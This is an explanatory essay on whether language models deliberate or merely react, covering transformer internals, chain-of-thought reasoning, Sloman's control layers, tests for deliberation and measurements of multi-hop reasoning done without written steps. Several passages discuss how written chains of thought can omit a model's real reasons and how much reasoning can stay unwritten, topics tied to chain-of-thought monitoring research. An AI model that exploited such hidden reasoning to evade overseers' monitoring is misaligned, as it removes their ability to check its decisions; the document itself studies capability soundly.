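# Reactive and deliberative processing in language models that reason in chain of thought

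## How a language model turns a prompt into reasoning and an answer

An animal, person or machine can act reactively, by responding directly to its situation, or deliberatively, by first representing possibilities and comparing them. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hard to classify as either. They produce text one small piece at a time by predicting what comes next, which sounds reactive. But the leading models now write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, which looks much like deliberation.

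*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 to the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing any steps. It could also have written 4 + 17 = 21, 21 * 2 = 42 and 42 + 7 = 49 before giving the answer. The network had to compute 49 somehow even when it answered immediately, and written steps may add nothing to what it could do without them. Telling whether the model deliberated in either case therefore requires some knowledge of how the network works.

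### Layers, attention and the residual stream

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In the book's example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The model actually predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are a single token, but the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers is 27 tokens long.

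Nearly all leading models compute these probabilities with a transformer, a type of neural network. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin say the stack has 12 to 96 layers or more. One run of the network, from the input through every layer to a prediction, is called a forward pass. The computation forms a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer.

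Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward network, which then processes each position separately. For attention, the layer computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. To update position i, it scores the match between that position's query q_i and the key k_j of each position j as q_i · k_j / √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights α_ij that add up to 1, and the result is the weighted sum of the values, Σ α_ij v_j. The sum includes only positions j ≤ i, so each position can use information from itself and earlier text, but not from later text.

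Jurafsky and Martin illustrate attention with a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". A layer updating the vector for "it" puts much of the weight on "chicken" and "road", the two things the pronoun could refer to. Each layer runs many of these attention heads in parallel, each with its own weights.

Both parts of a layer add their results to the vector they read rather than replacing it, so the vector at a given position is a running total of everything the layers have contributed so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information from each layer to later ones. The paper describes attention heads as moving information from one token's stream to another's. Whatever a layer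 adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, a final step converts the last position's vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

### From one token to the next

Suppose the model is writing out its steps and the text so far ends in "4 + 17 =". The network runs, and the top of the last column gives a probability for every token, ideally with most of the weight on "21". A simple procedure outside the network then picks a token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by taking the most likely one. If it picks "21", the program appends that token to the text, converts it to a vector and places the vector at the bottom of a new column. The network runs again with the added column, and this repeats until the model generates a special token that marks the end of its response.

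The network doesn't have to rerun the columns for earlier tokens, because serving software stores their keys and values from every layer in the KV cache. According to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), each new token reads all the stored entries and adds one more per layer. A later token can therefore use the internal states that the network computed over the earlier words, as well as the words themselves.

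In a standard transformer, information moves only upward through the layers and forward along the text. Attention can carry a result from one token position to a later one, but the result arrives at a higher layer than where the attention head read it. If a result first appears at the output of layer 60, layer 61 and the layers above it can use it, at the same position or any later one, but layers 1 to 60 can't use it at any position. The result can reach those lower layers only if the model writes it as a token, which then becomes input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI laboratories and institutes, makes the same point and concludes that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the written text. The limit doesn't apply to models that researchers have built to loop through their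 layers or feed vectors back without writing them as text.

To answer the sum at once, the model has to compute 21 in some layer, 42 in a higher one and 49 in a still higher one, by the last layer. The feedforward weights are the same at every position but differ from layer to layer, so if 21 first appears above the lower layers, the arithmetic they have learned can't be applied to it, and the higher layers must have learned arithmetic too. If the model writes "21", the number enters at the bottom and all the layers can process it.

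*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's computation in terms of serial depth, the number of computational steps that must happen one after another. Information travels at most L steps in one pass through L layers, and the only way to lengthen the path is to produce a token and feed it back. A 96-layer model has a serial depth of at most 96 layers per pass. After it writes fifty tokens, the longest available path is on the order of 50 × 96, or 4,800 layers.

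However, each chosen token carries little information back into the network. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while the residual stream in a large model can have tens of thousands of dimensions, each holding a number. Most of what the network computed to produce "21" stays at the token position where it was computed, and later positions can access it only at the same layer. The text includes "21" but not how the network reached it or how close another token came to being chosen.

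### Why "a single forward pass" is a loose phrase

Researchers often say that a model that answers immediately does so "in a single forward pass". That pass involves a separate column of layers for every token of the prompt. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the network can process the prompt tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start, whereas each generated token depends on the one before. The software may process a long prompt in several chunks, but the direction of flow stays the same. In the example, the column over the closing bracket could already hold 21 by the time the column over the equals sign uses it.

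These extra columns seem to help some models answer correctly. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer mathematics problems immediately, with only a number. The prompts gave the problem once, repeated it, or followed it with filler such as counting from 1 to 300. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5 went from 45% correct to 51% with filler, and the type of filler (counting, rows of dots or dummy Latin) made little difference. On generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, five copies of the problem raised its score from 46% to 60%. Since filler has no bearing on the problem, the natural explanation is that the network uses the additional columns to compute. GPT-4o, however, gained nothing measurable, and Gemini 3 Pro did much better on arithmetic with repeats but fell from 53% to 32% with filler.

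More columns make the computation wider but not deeper, because each column still has the same number of layers. He and colleagues make this point about longer inputs in general. The loose phrase also obscures the fact that an answer of several tokens takes several passes, so the network already has the first digits as input when it computes the last. "Performance without written reasoning" is a better name for what experiments like Greenblatt's measure.

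### Chain of thought and reasoning models

Writing out the steps became a standard technique after *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how much it could help. The paper defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps. The researchers put a few worked examples into the prompt, each with its steps written out, and the model continued in the same way. With eight such examples and no change to its weights, Google's PaLM 540B set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that had extra training for the task and a second program to check its answers.

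Reasoning models are trained to write a chain of thought without being asked. Developers give the model problems with checkable answers, for instance in mathematics, let it write at length, and reward it when the final answer is right. This reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to favor the kinds of writing that tend to end in correct answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that the training usually applies no direct standard to the chain itself, which, like the network's internal activations, improves only through what it contributes to the result. Training therefore favors chains that help the model reach correct answers, whether or not they accurately describe how it got there.

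They also separate tasks a model can do only by writing its steps down from tasks where it writes them but could succeed without them. Our sum belongs to the second group, at least for Opus 4.5, which can do it without writing any steps. For a weaker model that needed the steps, the same text would belong to the first. The second group is sizable and growing. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 on 43 benchmarks with written reasoning blocked. GPT-5.5 got about half the answers right on questions that take a person roughly three minutes, and the length of question that frontier models can answer at that rate has doubled about once a year since 2019. Written reasoning therefore doesn't by itself show that the model needed it to reach the answer.

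### Probes and interventions

To find out how a language model gets from a prompt to a token, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers computed inside the network as it runs. One tool is the probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as its language, from the activations. Researchers run the network on many texts, record the activations at some layer and position, and train the probe on them. If the probe also succeeds on texts it has not seen, those activations contain information about the property.

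The residual stream can easily carry information that no later layer uses, because it keeps what a layer adds until another layer removes it. To show that the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the activations partway through a forward pass and see whether the output changes. They can replace an activation with one from a different run (patching), swap one concept's vector for another's, add a vector (steering), or remove part of the activations (ablation).

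Reading a model's activations and editing them can lead to different conclusions about which representations a task depends on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude read a passage in Spanish, and a readout of its activations found the word "Spanish" whatever the task was. The researchers then replaced the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude now answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Only the first task depended on the representation that the readout had found, so Claude must have also held information about the language in some other form. An edit that changes nothing may therefore have missed the copy of the information that the task depends on.

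The question about the sum has two parts, and the first concerns the network alone. When a model answers 49 at once, does the forward pass only map a prompt to a response, or can the layers build up possibilities and compare them before producing the output? The values 21 and 42 do appear inside Opus 4.5 during this sum, but that doesn't show that it compares possibilities, because a fixed routine also produces intermediate results without comparing anything.

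The other half of the question is whether the deliberation happens in the text or the text is only a trace of it. He and colleagues describe an ongoing debate over whether the content of long chains does computational work or is largely decorative. Two findings support the decorative view: filler text reproduces some of the gains, and chains often omit the real reasons for an answer. The architecture supports the computational view, because a result computed in a late layer can reach earlier layers only through the generated text. The two halves of the question may have different answers. A network might weigh several options in its activations and then write an account that mentions only one. Or each pass might only react to the text so far, while the passes together use the growing text to make a comparison that no single pass could complete.

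## Tests that separate deliberating from reacting

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman proposed in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (1996) that the human mind has three kinds of control, which may have evolved at different times. He called them reactive, deliberative and meta-management.

### Three layers of control

A reactive system responds as soon as a triggering condition holds, unless another reaction blocks the response. Signals from the senses and internal monitors spread through dedicated circuits that work in parallel, and these produce action. The circuits could be neurons, if-then rules or ordinary program code. According to Sloman, a purely reactive system can't construct representations of several possible actions, evaluate them and choose one before performing any of them.

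Reactive systems can produce complex behavior. Termites appear to have only reactive mechanisms, yet they build mounds with air conditioning and nursery chambers (Sloman, 2001, *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*). Reactive systems can also learn and have changing internal states. Some researchers use "reactive" only for systems with no internal state, but Sloman points out in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* that such systems would lack features that even the simplest organisms have.

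A reactive system fails when it has no suitable response to a situation. It could try new combinations of actions, but K choices from N types of action give about N^K combinations. Ten choices from ten types give ten billion, and trying them in the world would be slow and dangerous. A deliberative system instead tries combinations on an internal model. To do this, it needs a memory where it can build temporary structures, such as plans, and keep several of them for comparison. Sloman calls this the core difference between deliberative and purely reactive systems.

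Sloman describes considering several ways to travel to a conference before he bought the tickets. None of the trips existed yet, and each had a structure, perhaps a train followed by a flight. He had to compare them before choosing, and to remember what he had worked out about one while considering the next. Deliberation in this sense therefore requires structured representations of things that don't exist, comparison of alternatives, and storage of partial results. The alternatives can also be explanations or predictions, and Sloman adds that the system may store them for later use. The memory doesn't have to be entirely internal. A chess player, for example, may use the board as an extension of short-term memory.

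Sloman places proto-deliberative systems between the two layers and counts them as a special kind of reactive system. A threat might trigger both a fight response and a flight response in an animal, and a competitive mechanism then selects one. Some researchers call this deliberation because the animal "chooses between options". Sloman objects that this label obscures how the animal differs from a system that can build new plans and search among them. He described further intermediate cases in an online working document, *Requirements for a Fully Deliberative Architecture*.

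The third layer, meta-management, monitors and controls deliberation. For example, it might detect that a problem has taken too long and stop work on it. A reasoning model that writes "this isn't working" and starts again seems to do something similar. But Sloman conjectures that many animals deliberate without monitoring themselves, so deliberation doesn't require meta-management.

The processes that build and compare plans may themselves consist of reactive mechanisms that operate on an internal world instead of the external one. Showing that every part of a system only reacts therefore doesn't show that the whole system only reacts. Solutions can also move from the deliberative layer to the reactive one. For example, a learner driver may deliberate about a task and do it automatically a year later.

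### Working memory and search as rival criteria

Psychologists make a similar distinction in human thinking. In the dual-process theory of Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, Type 1 processes run automatically and don't require working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Type 2 processes use working memory and involve decoupling, which means keeping an imagined situation separate from beliefs about the real one. Type 2 thinking tends to be slower and more effortful, but Evans and Stanovich don't define it by speed or effort.

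A well-known puzzle shows the difference between deliberating and reacting. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents. If they check that price, they find that the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, so they have to try again. Someone who has seen the puzzle before can give the correct answer, 5 cents, at once, without testing any prices.

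Speed and effort are poor guides to what a language model is doing, because a standard transformer runs the same number of layers for an easy token as for a hard one. Working memory is also hard to locate in a transformer. The residual stream and the KV cache store far more than a person can keep in mind, and it isn't obvious which part of them should count. Decoupling, which means representing a situation without acting as if it were real, is easier to apply to language models. For example, someone who plans for a fire has to represent the building as burning without running out of it. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, similarly suggests that artificial systems could hold some information in "encapsulated" modes that block its normal uses.

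Machine learning researchers draw a different contrast, between direct and amortized optimization. To find the action a with the highest value V(a, s) in situation s, a direct optimizer searches when it has to choose, generating candidate actions, estimating V for each and returning the best. An amortized optimizer returns π(s), where π is a function it learned earlier from many examples. Most of its computation happens in training and is spread over all later uses. A navigation app that computes a route is a direct optimizer, and a taxi driver who knows the way from years of practice is close to an amortized one. The app can switch from the fastest route to the cheapest by changing V. The driver may be quicker, but only on the kinds of trip they have practiced.

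Direct optimization closely resembles deliberation, but some direct optimizers don't deliberate. They adjust a single candidate, perhaps just a number, until its score stops improving, without representing situations or holding a set of plans. The contrast between direct and amortized optimization is also hard to apply to a language model. Everything the model can do came from training, which makes it amortized by origin, but it might have learned a procedure for searching. Knowing how the model acquired an ability therefore isn't enough to tell which kind of computation it performs when using that ability.

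### Five tests

These criteria lead to five tests that researchers can apply to a mechanism, whether it is made of neurons, circuits or text.

The most basic test, *used intermediate results*, requires that the system produce partial results on the way to its response and that the response depend on them. It comes from the storage requirement and from working memory. In a transformer, showing this dependence takes an intervention as well as a probe. For the expression ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7, researchers would replace the internal 21 with 22, and a model that uses this value should then answer 51 instead of 49. If it still answers 49, and the researchers have ruled out a second copy of the 21, it fails the test. Passing doesn't prove much by itself, because a pocket calculator also passes.

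To pass the test of *represented possibilities*, a system must represent something that isn't the case, such as the position after a chess move it hasn't made, and keep it separate from what it treats as actual. This is a form of decoupling that doesn't depend on human psychology. A transformer would pass if its activations represented that future position and editing this representation changed the move. It would fail if its relevant activations represented only the text it had already read. The probabilities at the end of a forward pass aren't enough, because a score for an unwritten token such as "Paris" doesn't represent what would follow from writing it. Competition among possible tokens is closer to proto-deliberation.

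*Compared alternatives* is the hardest of the five to establish. The system must hold at least two options, evaluate each, and choose based on the comparison. Competition can look the same from outside, because several options are active there too and one wins. But in competition an option's strength comes directly from cues in the present situation, while in comparison it comes from the consequences the system has worked out. Researchers can therefore test for comparison by leaving the input alone, changing the represented consequence of one option, and seeing whether the choice flips. With a chain of thought, they can do this by editing the text. If a model has written that the train takes nine hours and the plane two, they can change the nine to one and let the model continue. If the model would choose the plane whatever the numbers were, its choice doesn't depend on the comparison it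 wrote.

Deliberation also has to cope with new problems, which requires *free recombination*. Sloman describes a general subsystem that creates new capabilities, rather than a dedicated circuit for each one. In the transformer, the 21 should be available for other purposes. If the prompt asked whether the number in brackets was odd, replacing 21 with 22 should change that answer too. A model would fail this test if the 21 fed only one arithmetic routine, or if the model could handle only combinations that appeared in its training data. The second failure is hard to check without access to that data. Global workspace theory, which holds that a mind makes selected information available to many specialized processes, is one account of how this flexibility could arise.

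The last test, *open-ended duration*, is whether processing can continue for as long as the problem needs. It comes mainly from direct optimization, where a harder problem may take a longer search, though plans of varying length and complexity also require it. No physical system can run forever, so the test depends on why processing stops. A forward pass fails by design because it ends after the last layer whether or not it has solved the problem. A model that writes a chain of thought can pass, up to its length limit, if it continues for longer on harder problems and the extra steps contribute to the answer. If removing those steps makes no difference to the answer, the longer text isn't evidence of longer deliberation.

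### A thermostat, a winner-take-all network and a chess program

Three much simpler systems show how the tests work.

| Test | Thermostat | Winner-take-all network | Tree-search chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used intermediate results | Trivially | Yes | Yes |
| Represented possibilities | No | No | Yes |
| Compared alternatives | No | No, they only compete | Yes |
| Free recombination | No | No | Only within chess |
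| Open-ended duration | No | No | Yes |

A digital thermostat subtracts the room temperature from its setting and turns on the heating if the difference is large enough. The difference is an intermediate result, in a minimal sense. A setting of 20 degrees in a room at 17 could also be seen as representing a possible temperature, but the thermostat didn't build that representation and doesn't use it to work out anything further, such as how long the room would take to warm up. It also doesn't compare courses of action. Each reading gets the same short response, even if the thermostat runs for years.

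In a winner-take-all network, each unit stands for a response and suppresses the others. Suppose one unit stands for fleeing and one for fighting, with cues of strength 0.8 and 0.6. Each unit's activity moves toward its own cue minus twice the other unit's activity, and can't fall below zero. If both start at zero, fleeing ends at 0.8 and fighting at 0, because 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 is negative. The outcome depends on the activities as intermediate results, but the network doesn't represent the consequences of either response. If the escape route ends at a cliff, the network still chooses fleeing, unless cliffs are among its cues. It takes longer to settle when the cues are nearly equal, but the extra time only magnifies the difference between them. The two units also form a loop, since each suppresses the other, so a loop isn't enough for deliberation.

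A tree-search chess program generates its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. Suppose it searches only one move and one reply ahead, and scores the replies to move A at +3 and −5 for itself and the replies to move B at +1 and 0. We can expect the opponent to choose the reply that is worse for the program, so A is worth −5, B is worth 0, and the program plays B. If someone changed the −5 in its memory to +5, A would be worth +3 and the program would play A even though the board was the same, as a system that compares alternatives should.

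With about 35 legal moves in each position, a chess program that looks four moves ahead has about 1.5 million positions to consider. Given more time, it can search deeper. It can also analyze positions that nobody has played before, but it can't plan a trip. Many chess programs use a neural network trained in advance to score the positions at the end of the search. The score is an amortized answer and the search that uses it is direct, so these programs deliberate using reactive parts.

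### Unrolled circuits and lookup tables

Suppose the program always searches exactly four moves deep. Some number of steps, T, is then enough for any position. Each step applies the same operation f to the contents of the memory, so the whole search is f applied T times. An engineer could in principle build T copies of the circuit for f and connect them in a row, with the output of each going into the next. This machine would have no loops and would play exactly the same moves. Any deliberation of bounded length can be unrolled this way, which is an objection to any definition of deliberation that relies on behavior or on the presence of loops.

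Sloman gives systems running feed-forward neural networks as an example of reactive systems. A single forward pass of a transformer is feed-forward, so by that standard it can't deliberate, whatever researchers find inside it. But the unrolled chess program still represents positions that aren't on the board, and changing −5 to +5 in the right copy still changes its move. It can no longer search deeper when given more time, and it lacks the reusable general subsystem that Sloman describes, since each copy performs only one step. These differences seem to be in how the machine uses its hardware rather than in whether it compares moves.

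A long search of this kind would be difficult for a transformer to implement, because it has a limited number of layers and each would have to learn the search step separately. A short search over a few options is more plausible, especially since the network could evaluate them in parallel.

The philosopher Ned Block took the objection further in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and replies with its next line. It could pass as a person for that long while only looking up its replies. Block concluded that the machine had no intelligence of its own and that all the intelligence it showed belonged to its programmers.

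Such a table would be too large to exist. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, the table would need 10^100 entries, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Sloman similarly argues that reactive systems could in principle behave just as deliberative ones do, but that a purely reactive system with human abilities would probably be too large to fit in the universe. In his view, deliberation is valuable because it makes such abilities feasible.

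Block's example is still a valid objection to judging by behavior alone, and Sloman agrees that no amount of observed behavior can determine the architecture behind it. The search program, its unrolled copy and a complete table of chess moves would all play the same game. Only an intervention can distinguish them, because the first two contain a −5 that someone can change, while the table contains only the final move. Similarly, a correct answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle is no evidence that a person worked it out if they already knew the puzzle.

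Behavior is some evidence of how a system produces its responses if we know the system's size. A language model is much too small to store a response to every possible input, as Block's table does, so when it responds sensibly to text that nobody has written before, it must be computing the response rather than looking it up. But it could be applying learned rules of thumb, which needn't involve comparing options.

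Chess programs can also use real lookup tables, called endgame tables, which other programs computed in advance for positions with seven or fewer pieces. A program may search in the middle of the game and look up its moves near the end, where it plays better than it could by searching. In between, it can search a few moves ahead until it reaches positions in the tables. The more positions the tables cover, the less the program has to search, and there is no obvious point at which it stops deliberating and starts reacting.

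The boundary is partly a matter of degree, as Sloman accepts when he describes many intermediate cases. Systems can differ in how many options they consider, how deeply they search and what range of problems they can deliberate about. But whether a system deliberated about a particular decision still has a definite answer. The system deliberated if it evaluated at least two represented possibilities and the result affected its choice, even if the deliberation was brief and limited to one kind of problem. The answer can differ from one decision to the next. For example, a model that compares two moves in the middle of a chess game may have played the opening from memory.

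## Chaining facts and sums without writing anything down

The question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two facts to answer. Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that has to reply with only the element's name can't write down 86 first, so any use it makes of the number has to happen in its activations.

Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call 86 the bridge entity. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat each fact as a function that maps one entity to another. If r₀ gives a person's age at death and r₁ gives the element with a given atomic number, the answer is r₁(r₀(Tesla)) = r₁(86) = radon. A model could compute the two functions in turn, or it could have learned the combined function directly and skip 86.

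A model could also get the right answer by a shortcut. The training text may already contain the whole chain, or mention the starting point and the answer together so often that the model associates them directly. The question's wording can also remove a hop. "The 17th US president" is almost another name for Andrew Johnson, so asking for that president's birthday is closer to a one-hop question. If the question asks which element's atomic number matches a famous person's age at death, even a blind guess has better odds than it seems, because most famous people die between 60 and 90, which leaves only about thirty likely elements.

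### The Texas between Dallas and Austin

The best-known evidence that a model can really follow such a chain comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They approximated the network with one whose internal units, called features, are easier to interpret, and traced how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the output.

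Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. The word "capital" activated features that push the model toward naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital features activated features that promote the word "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly, in parallel with the path through Texas.

To check that the Texas features mattered, the researchers replaced them with features for California, which they had recorded on a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although Dallas was still in the prompt. Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", though replacements that weren't US states sometimes had to be stronger to have an effect.

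A simple association between Dallas and Austin can't explain these results. The model could use California features in the same way as Texas features, so the later step took the state as an input. Replacing 21 with 22 in a sum provides the same kind of evidence. But this evidence comes from one short chain of very familiar facts, and the tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

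### Why early models got stuck on the second hop

Evidence from a year earlier was much weaker. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested Llama 2 models on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They measured whether mentioning the song made the singer, Stevie Wonder, easier to read from the activations. They also measured whether strengthening that signal brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave when the prompt named Stevie Wonder. For some types of question, the models seemed to use this two-step route more than 80% of the time. On average, however, the evidence was strong only for the first hop, which in this example goes from the song to the singer. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

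One explanation is that the model identifies the bridge entity too late, in layers above those that store the next fact. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this by copying activations from later layers into earlier ones and running the network again. In up to 66% of the cases a model had gotten wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. The model often had both facts but couldn't combine them in the right order.

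In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues avoided shortcuts by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts that no earlier text could have connected. The models learned the individual facts but failed to combine two of them without writing out their reasoning. They could, however, combine a made-up fact with one they already knew from their original training.

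Success in the mixed case is good evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, because the model can't have memorized an answer that depends on an invented fact. The failure with two invented facts is harder to interpret. A well-known fact appears in many contexts during a model's original training, and the model may store it in several layers, so that it is available for either hop. A fact from a brief round of extra training may be available in only one place. If so, the failure is partly due to how the models learned the facts, and the test underestimates what they can do with ordinary knowledge.

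### From two hops to ten

By January 2026, the best models could chain ordinary facts with moderate success. On a set of questions like the one about Tesla, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. The questions linked unrelated facts through numbers, so the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers. Always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

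These figures include the benefit of filler tokens, the irrelevant text that also raised mathematics scores in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Without filler tokens, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning also can't be turned off, so there is a small chance that it sometimes used hidden reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, at least, had the knowledge it needed. It knew 99.7% of the individual facts and answered 96.8% of the chained questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning, but without writing it did even worse than Opus 4.

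Adding facts is much easier for the models than chaining them. Asked to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Leonhard Euler died, Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number was such a sum, Opus 4.5 fell to 7% and Gemini to 36%, even though naming an element from its atomic number is trivial on its own.

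The architecture suggests why. A network can look up two facts in parallel, in the same layers, and add them a few layers later. Naming the element then takes another lookup, which can't start until the sum is ready. Opus 4.5 seems to have had trouble recalling facts in late layers rather than chaining them. When the prompt included tables of all the facts and repeated them along with the question, the model followed two or three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time.

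OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought) reports that the model made no errors on a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops. GPT-5.5 scored 63% on the same task.

Astra still becomes less accurate as it has to recall more facts in a row. In one question, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra got this right in all 20 attempts. Its accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade as the national capital farthest down the Danube, to 62% when it also described the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20% when it also described Ulm as the city where Einstein was born. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, got 30% on the shortest version and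 almost nothing on the others.

Astra reportedly runs the text through some of its layers more than once, which would let it look up a fact in the same layers at two different stages. Its total serial depth still seems to be no more than about twice GPT-4's. If looping explains the improvement, Astra's scores are weak evidence of what a standard transformer can do in one pass through its layers.

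### How much human work fits into an unwritten answer

Most problems don't divide neatly into hops, so another measure is how long a person would need for the hardest questions a model can answer without writing. Greenblatt estimated in December 2025 that Opus 4.5 could solve, with 50% reliability, mathematics problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes. Ward and colleagues extended this method to many other kinds of task to get their three-minute figure for GPT-5.5.

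The human times are for someone with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks came with recorded times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples from real people. As a separate check, the researchers measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini used for a correct answer across eight attempts. On that scale, GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens.

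They then fitted the curve p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s) to each model's success rate, where t is the time a human takes to answer a question and s is how steeply success falls as questions get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is one half, so h is the model's time horizon.

The estimates are quite uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's horizon runs from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The central estimate is that the horizon doubles every 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days. Using only the questions with measured human times gives a similar doubling time of 349 days, but with an upper limit of more than five years. The o3-mini scale gives 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days. The horizon's growth since 2019 is therefore much better established than its length for any particular model.

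Models have improved faster when they can write out their reasoning, with their time horizon on software tasks doubling about every 182 days. Ward and colleagues found that the trends with and without written reasoning separated after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the progress since then to reasoning in text.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but this depends heavily on an assumption about longer questions. The benchmarks were too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, and there were so few long questions for it to fail that the fitted curve was almost flat, with 80% reliability at one minute and 50% at two and a half hours. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with questions of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every one wrong. This reduced the estimate from 150 minutes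 to about 19. Nobody has tested whether Astra would score zero on two-hour questions, so the bottom of their range, 8 minutes, is safer to rely on than the top, and it is still above the 7 minutes that Ward and colleagues had projected for 2028.

Human minutes also don't measure serial steps. A person may spend three minutes on long multiplication or trying to remember a formula, while a network can retrieve many things at once. Astra fails some chained questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. So a 15-minute horizon doesn't mean the network works through anything like 15 minutes of human thought step by step.

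### When the answer appears before the middle fact

Liu and colleagues found that bridge entities often don't appear in earlier layers than the answer, as they should if a network follows a chain hop by hop. They tested two fairly small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B, on questions with up to four hops, and analyzed only those where a model got the whole question and every separate fact right. They read activations with Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a different prompt and lets the model continue, so that the activation's content comes out as text.

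On two-hop questions, Llama 3-8B showed the expected order, with the bridge readable at the name that starts the chain from about layer 4.6 on average and the answer readable at the end of the question from about layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the final answer was readable at the end of the question from about layer 4.2, before the first bridge became readable at the starting name at about layer 5.6. At the last token itself, the order was reversed, with the answer appearing first and the first bridge last, at about layer 19.

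Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, across several tokens, and that attention in the deeper layers picks out the answer. An early trace of the answer would act somewhat like an intuition. They tested this by scrambling the starting name, copying single activations from the scrambled run into a normal one, and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The early traces affected the outcome, more so in the weaker model and on questions with more hops.

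This challenges the assumption that language models answer all such questions the way the Dallas circuit does, but the four-hop questions may have been easy to guess. Llama 3-8B answered 41% of them correctly when it knew all the separate facts, the same share as for three-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model, was near chance on four-hop questions designed to block shortcuts, so Llama is unlikely to have done so well by working through every link. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed their knowledge of the first fact. The reversed order probably reflects what a network does when it can avoid the chain, and it doesn't show how networks handle chains they can't avoid.

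Small models may hardly be able to chain facts at all. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters and most of them on a trillion tokens of text. In the test, the prompt gave the birth years of three people, matched three more people to them with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked when someone in the second group was born. Almost every model scored within five points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, scoring about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

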